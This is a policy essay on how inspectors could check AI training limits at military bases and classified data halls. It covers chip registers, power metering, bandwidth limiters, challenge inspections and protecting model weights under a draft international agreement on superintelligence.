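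Under the treaty, inspectors looking for signs of a nuclear explosion could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Within it, the host state could declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, or 5% of the largest permitted inspection area. The sites would need clear boundaries and gaps of at least 20 metres between them.

The inspectors could go right up to each boundary and look in. If they could credibly show that completing their inspection required doing something inside, the host state would have to let some of them in for that task, though it could still cover sensitive equipment.

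A fixed limit is useful because it stops the host state from declaring a whole base secret. But these limits would do little to expose a data centre. Four square kilometres is about 990 acres, so the 785-acre campus planned at Paducah would fit inside one restricted site. A compact building for 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up about one two-thousandth of such a site. Most evidence of computing also stays inside the building, whereas a nuclear explosion can leave evidence over a wide area.

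### What carries over to computing

The arrangements at Y-12 and K-Area would suit a declared data hall fairly well. Inspectors can count chips, measure a sample of them and watch them with cameras, as they can with drums. Chips are also safer to handle than plutonium, and the host state can move them to a separate room or design the campus so that inspectors never pass through a secret area.

However, drums can sit untouched for years, while in a working data hall technicians constantly replace failed parts and owners install newer chips. Inspectors therefore could not just seal the racks and leave. The period after dilution work began at K-Area is probably a better guide for data halls than the quieter early years there.

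The timetable for challenge inspections would also need changing. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 1,250 servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh roughly 160 tonnes, and eight lorries carrying 20 tonnes each could take them away. With the minimum notice, the host state has 24 hours before it must start recording departures, and it keeps those records itself until the inspectors reach the site. A determined government with a large crew could disconnect all the servers in a day and remove them, so the inspectors would find the power lines and cooling equipment but no chips.

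The rules on what a host state may hide would cause more trouble. Both the chemical convention and the American nuclear protocol allow the host to cover computers and log them off. This normally hides nothing inspectors need at a chemical plant or uranium store, but at an AI data centre the computers are what they have come to inspect. Rules for AI inspections therefore could not simply copy these clauses.

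The biggest difference is what remains after the forbidden work stops. Uranium particles can survive a thorough clean-up. Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran before letting the IAEA take samples there in 2003. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested enrichment machines at the workshop.

A training run leaves behind a model, data and logs, but the owner can erase them. A copy of the model may also be easy to carry out of the site. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive, and challenge inspectors are not allowed to search people leaving a site. The chips that trained the model would look the same as chips that had only answered users' questions.

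Electricity records might show that the chips in the hall had been running, but not what they had computed. To learn that, the verifier would need records made during the computation and kept where the host state could not alter them.

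## Writing inspection rules for AI computing at these sites

Because a finished training run leaves little evidence, inspectors need rules that apply before a run starts. Negotiators have four broad options for bases and weapons laboratories: forbid AI computing there, allow it under managed access, exempt a limited amount, or rely only on satellites and other national technical means to monitor the sites.

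The best choice depends on the site. A commercial campus can usually be built elsewhere, so there is a good case for keeping it off military land. Governments are unlikely to give up military AI altogether, so classified halls will probably need managed access, with physical limits on how the chips are connected.

### What the draft agreement would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives negotiators a full text to start from. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The draft sets limits on the total number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The table shows how quickly two groups of H100s could reach each limit, assuming, as the draft does, that the chips run at half their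 maximum 8-bit speed.

| Limit | Rule above it | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 2 years | 1.2 days |

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The limits are deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the prohibited amount of computing.

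A classified hall with 10,000 H100s could exceed the strictest limit in little more than a day. Yearly inspections would be far too slow to catch this, so the draft would require continuous monitoring. A looser limit of 10^26 FLOP would give inspectors more time, because the same hall would need about four months to reach it.

### Four ways to treat a military site

#### Forbidding AI computing

Scher and Thiergart propose the rule "No colocation with sensitive military facilities". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites "when possible" among its best practices.

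Under a ban, the presence of a large AI cluster on a base would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was computing. Inspectors could also visit the country's declared data centres without passing through a weapons plant.

However, inspectors would still have to check that the base contained no undeclared AI computing, which is harder than visiting a declared hall because a base can have hundreds of buildings. Governments would also have to close or move facilities they value. France would have to move Asgard out of Mont-Valérien, and the US Army would lose the computing it expects to receive as rent from Fort Bliss and Dugway.

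The ban is much more practical for leased campuses. Their commercial customers do not need to be on a base, and the Army has kept the right to end its leases. Negotiators would still have to define the forbidden area. A minimum distance from restricted areas would be better than a ban on all land inside a site's outer boundary, which would rule out the whole of Savannah River, even the parts far from anything secret.

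The draft agreement also has a co-location rule, but its purpose is to make it easier to check what AI chips do. States should avoid mixing the chips with unrelated computers in a declared facility. The agreement does not ban AI computing on bases, and large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors can monitor them. If inspectors cannot, the owner must move the chips, which would have the same effect as a ban for a base that refused all monitoring.

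#### Managed access

Article VII, the draft's main provision for military sites, would let the technical body use different methods at different facilities, depending on how sensitive each one is and how likely it is to be used for AI. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The commentary says that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that someone must still verify that their data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work.

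Wasil and colleagues' list of inspection tasks does not distinguish between civilian and military sites. They suggest a principle that would suit both: inspectors could have enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to see exactly what the computers are doing.

Article VII would rely most heavily on automated devices at the most sensitive sites, but many of those devices do not exist yet. Where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A defence ministry would therefore have to choose between admitting more inspectors and losing the use of its chips until the devices were ready, and many ministries would refuse both.

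The commentary recognises that other governments might also object that the United States and China had written lighter rules for themselves. One remedy would be to apply the same test everywhere, such as a limit on unexplained chip-hours, and vary only how inspectors carry it out.

#### Exempting a capped amount

Negotiators could instead let each country keep some military computing that nobody inspects. The size of a safe exemption depends on the training limit:

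largest safe number of chips = training limit ÷ (calculations per chip per second × seconds allowed)

Under the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an exemption that had to stay safe for two years could cover only 16 H100s, too few for a useful military programme. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, it could cover about 1,600. An exemption for 10,000 H100s would be safe for two years only if the limit were above 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

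The cap would have to cover a whole country rather than each site. Harack and colleagues assume, deliberately pessimistically, that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, twenty exempt halls of 1,600 chips each could work as one cluster of 32,000.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. That would limit the number of inspections and the secrets at risk, but a government could then move its forbidden work to medium-sized clusters, which would be exempt.

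Without access, the verifier would have to check the cap by tracking chips and counting those missing from the declared sites. The uncertainty in today's public chip count is far larger than any of these caps, so an exemption would have to wait until there is a good chip register.

#### Relying on national technical means

Monitoring by satellite and intelligence is the easiest option to negotiate because states can do it without being let into the sites. The draft would forbid states from interfering with one another's monitoring or deliberately hiding things from it.

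Detecting large data centres from outside could be enough for an agreement that limited only their number or size. It would not be enough for one that limited training. Harack and colleagues conclude that states have no reliable way to learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation. An analyst might find a 16 MW hall by its chillers and still not know whether it was being used to translate intercepted messages or train a new model.

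### The inspection, step by step

If the negotiators choose managed access, inspections could follow the procedure below, which combines the draft agreement with methods from other proposals. Most of its steps would also apply at an ordinary data centre.

#### Declaring the chips

The draft gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing each cluster's location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could watch.

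For a classified hall, the host state could submit an encrypted register of its computers and decrypt only the entries that inspectors selected. The state could not secretly change the other entries later, and the inspectors would not get a complete list of its military computers.

#### Separating the hall from its neighbours

The AI hall should have its own fence and entrance, so that inspectors can reach it without crossing the rest of the base. The Air Force already says it will try to arrange this for its tenants. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, which could be difficult at remote bases.

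The hall also needs its own power feed. On a shared feed, inspectors would have to subtract the electricity used by barracks and workshops, and the host state might consider those figures secret. The meter should also record power from backup generators and batteries, or the hall could run for days on unrecorded power.

If a cluster had a single network connection to the outside world, inspectors could monitor all the data entering or leaving it in one place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines this approach, which avoids attaching a device to each chip or server. The monitor would reveal little about work that stayed inside the cluster, so inspectors would also need other methods.

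#### Checking the design during construction

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for hidden rooms through design verification, a method from nuclear inspections in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. This works best while the walls and cable trenches are open.

The first campuses on American bases could be finished before any agreement exists. The host state could still photograph each stage of construction and keep the photographs under seal. Inspectors would have to trust that the set was complete, but they could partly check it against satellite images from the same dates.

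#### Counting the chips

Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. At a large campus, they could check a random sample rather than every chip, because a sample can reveal a large shortage. They would also watch the exits for undeclared equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes a minimum stay for chips at each facility, so that an owner cannot always claim that missing chips have just left.

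#### Installing meters and monitors

After the count, inspectors would seal the cabinets and install devices that keep working between visits.

| Device | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened a cabinet or moved chips | In routine use at nuclear sites |
| Sealed power meters | How much electricity the hall uses | Meters exist; inferring the type of work is still research |
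| Bandwidth limiters | Whether separate groups of chips can train together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Network monitors between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Research |
| Security features in chips | Which programs and models the chips ran | Some are common, but not secure enough against governments |
| Trusted cluster for repeating work | Whether declared work gives the declared results | Still to be built |

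Nuclear inspectors have extensive experience with the simplest devices. According to the draft, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

Bandwidth limiters are the most promising of the newer devices for a classified hall, because inspectors can check them without seeing any data. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical switch that limits a group of chips' communication with the outside to either about 400 gigabits a second, which is full speed, or 1 megabit a second. They calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, requires each group of 128 chips to send about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds. To answer questions, the same group needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. The 1-megabit setting is fast enough for that, but sending one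 set of training corrections would take 75 days.

A developer could compress the corrections, but even at one bit per weight each set would take nearly five days. The owner might also hide a radio among the chips, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a signal-blocking metal cage. The switch would need to return to full speed occasionally to load a new model, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used those periods for training.

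The groups must also be small, because a large one could soon reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP by itself. By the draft's figures, 128 H100s could do so in about three months. Sixteen would take two years, though they could exceed the lower limit on further training in 73 days.

Inspectors could learn much more from network monitors and chip features. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are secure processors that would sit beside AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure and check the chips' work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that installing them in government and military data centres could matter even more than installing them in commercial ones. They could support a claim that a particular data centre had done no significant forbidden work, but would reveal nothing about data centres that lack them.

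In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed network monitors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still had to design or identify. It also predicted that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues classify rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

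#### Reviewing the work

Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft would require the owner to submit the code and data for review. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing. They could read sensitive material on site but not take away any storage devices.

Inspectors at a classified data hall could not check the computing work themselves without learning its secrets. A better method would be to rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work on a separate cluster that both the inspectors and the host state had checked, and to release only a pass or fail result. The inspectors would have to trust the cluster's hardware, and the host state would have to trust that the cluster kept no data. Nobody has yet built a cluster that meets both conditions.

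#### Resolving anomalies

Meters fail and staff make recording errors, so the first response to an odd reading should be to ask for an explanation. The draft gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, another state can request a challenge inspection.

Once the Executive Council approves an inspection, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member state could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Both rules are stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the host can have five days to grant access and inspectors may not search people.

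The draft requires the council to approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious weakness. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own base. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Negotiators on AI could copy that rule, or at least deny the accused state a vote.

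The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country could also be too low. If a country had 100 monitored sites, and each had a 1% chance of an unexplained reading on any day, there would be 365 such readings a year. The states would have to settle at least 345 of them without a challenge inspection.

### Secrets on both sides

#### Neighbouring work

Inspectors could notice aircraft, guards or deliveries unrelated to AI on their way to a data hall. A separate entrance and covered windows would prevent most of this, but they would help less if an inspector returned every week and could learn the base's routine from its traffic and noise. A host state might also use this risk as an excuse to delay entry.

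#### Sensors that collect too much

A meter that reports every second could reveal when a military hall is busy, perhaps the night before an operation. The host state could ask for daily totals, released after a month. But 10,000 H100s can exceed the draft's strictest limit in 1.2 days, so inspectors would learn about a violation weeks after it ended. A sealed device could store the detailed readings and raise an alarm only when they crossed an agreed limit, though both sides would need to trust it.

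The host state might also suspect that the verifier has hidden a microphone or transmitter in the equipment it supplies. Suppose the verifier brings 20 identical meters, and the host picks two at random to install and takes the other 18 apart. If the verifier has tampered with one meter, it has only a 10% chance of being installed in the hall. The inspectors would still have to guard the two chosen meters until they were sealed in place, in case the host tampered with them.

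#### Military capacity

A rival that knew the number of chips in a hall would have some idea of what the armed forces could do with AI. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so each would get the other's figures.

The host could report a range instead. If it said a hall held between 8,000 and 12,000 H100s, the rival would learn less, but as many as 4,000 could be missing without contradicting the declaration. Those 4,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The encrypted register would be a better compromise because each entry would be exact, even though inspectors would see only a few entries.

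#### Targets

A register of AI sites could help an enemy decide what to attack. This worry is hard to dismiss because the draft would authorise military action against AI hardware as a last resort. Its commentary presents consolidating chips as an advantage because they become easier to watch and disable. The commentary also cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Inspectors had known about some of those facilities, including Fordow, for years.

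Keeping the register confidential would do little to protect a gigawatt campus, which any state with satellites can find. It would protect a small hall better, but only until someone leaked the list. The danger of attack also strengthens the case against co-location. According to the commentary, states could probably shut down most data centres without much harm to people nearby. But a strike on a campus near Savannah River's plutonium store would be far riskier.

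#### What the verifier must protect

Requesting a challenge inspection can expose the verifier's intelligence sources. The verifier can send its evidence to the technical body in confidence, but the draft would also give it to the accused superpower. Random inspections would help because they require no accusation. Inspectors also need to keep their choice of samples secret until the last moment, or the host could prepare the selected servers in advance.

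### Guarding models from theft

Inspection conflicts most with preventing theft when inspectors need digital access. Inspectors can count chips and check cables without a password, but one who reads training code or receives a copy of the model could help a rival reproduce it.

The draft would require a state to give the technical body, on request, saved versions of a model from any monitored training run, including the finished model. Under another article, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Yet the technical body must share all the information it receives with the United States and China, so the treaty would need to state plainly that model weights are an exception. Even then, the technical body would become an attractive target for thieves, because it could hold models from many developers.

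Keeping the models at the data centre would be safer, with inspectors running their tests there and leaving with only the results. The host could substitute another model, so the inspectors would need a way to confirm they were testing the right one.

Some measures that protect the model also help inspectors. A bandwidth limiter slows both theft of the weights and a training run, but limiting each group of chips separately is not enough to prevent theft. If a thief compressed a model with a trillion weights to one bit per weight, sending it through one 1-megabit-per-second connection would take nearly 12 days. If 625 groups each sent a different part through their own connections, it could take less than half an hour.

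A second limit, on how fast data can leave the whole building, would help. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, 10,000 chips answering questions would need to send out about 11 megabits a second in total. At that rate, sending out a stolen model would take about a day and leave no capacity for real answers, so staff would probably notice.

The draft lists on-chip features that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. A general would see these as a way for a foreign power to switch off military computers in a war. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect against a single hostile government, but not against someone who found a flaw in the shutdown feature. It would be wiser to leave remote shutdown out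 of chips used in classified halls.

### A campus and a classified hall on one base

An imaginary base has a 1 GW leased campus and, a few kilometres away, a 16 MW classified hall. Both use H100s at a PUE of 1.2, so the campus has about 640,000 chips and the hall about 10,000.

The host state declares both the campus and the hall. The campus owner submits a full register, and the Army submits an encrypted one for the hall. The campus already has its own entrance, but it shares a power feed with the hall. A 1% metering error on that feed could be about 10 MW, nearly two-thirds of the hall's total power. Once the hall has its own feed, a 1% error is only 0.16 MW, enough to power about 100 chips.

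Inspectors watch the campus being built and compare it with the plans. The hall is an old building, so they can check only the rooms they are shown and take measurements to see whether the walls leave space for other rooms.

Next, the inspectors count. If the owner has secretly moved 10,000 chips out of the campus, inspectors who look for 190 randomly selected serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. In the hall, they can count all 1,250 eight-chip servers, with the screens off and the labels on neighbouring equipment covered.

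The Army says it uses the hall only to run finished models. Inspectors divide the chips into 625 groups of 16, put a limiter on each group, and seal the cables. They can then be fairly sure that the hall is not training a large model across its groups, without learning anything about the questions it answers. A single group could still break the rules by further training an existing model over 73 days, so the inspectors also ask to repeat a few samples of the hall's work. The Army refuses because no trusted cluster exists.

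The campus trains large models openly, so limiters would defeat its purpose. Its owner accepts network monitors and gives inspectors a record of the campus's work. A few months later, the recorded work accounts for all but 12 MW of the campus's electricity use. That gap is only 1.2% of the total and could come from meter errors combined with poor records, but 12 MW could also power a hidden room with 7,700 H100s.

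The inspectors respond by putting a meter on each of the campus's ten buildings. At 100 MW per building, a 1% error is 1 MW, or about 640 chips. The readings match the records for nine buildings but not the tenth. The owner explains that it added pumps there, and an inspector confirms this in an afternoon. If the extra load had been inside the classified hall, confirming the cause could have taken weeks of negotiation.

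The inspectors would probably spend most of their time on disputes about the hall, although it has less than 2% of the base's chips. If the campus were off the base, those disputes would at least not interrupt work there.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China still have no agreement that would let them inspect each other's data centres, but they have agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned their next exchange for November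 at the latest.

An incident channel lets governments warn each other when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give either one the right to count the other's chips. Trump has also shown little interest in limits, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and gives foreign inspectors no access, but it could give companies some practice in opening their data centres to outsiders.

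Supporters of verification want to develop the tools before governments need them. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for government support for such work, so that the two countries could slow automated AI development without having to trust each other. A tested network monitor would also give participants in the dialogue something specific to discuss.

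Inspections may be a long way off even if the talks go well. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Soviet objections to on-site inspection also delayed arms control during the Cold War.

Under a more modest early step in the draft agreement, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other once a year where their most important AI systems run and how much capacity those data centres have. The United States could include its leased campuses while revealing little, since much of that information is already public. Listing the classified halls would be harder for both countries, and each would probably wait for the other to go first.
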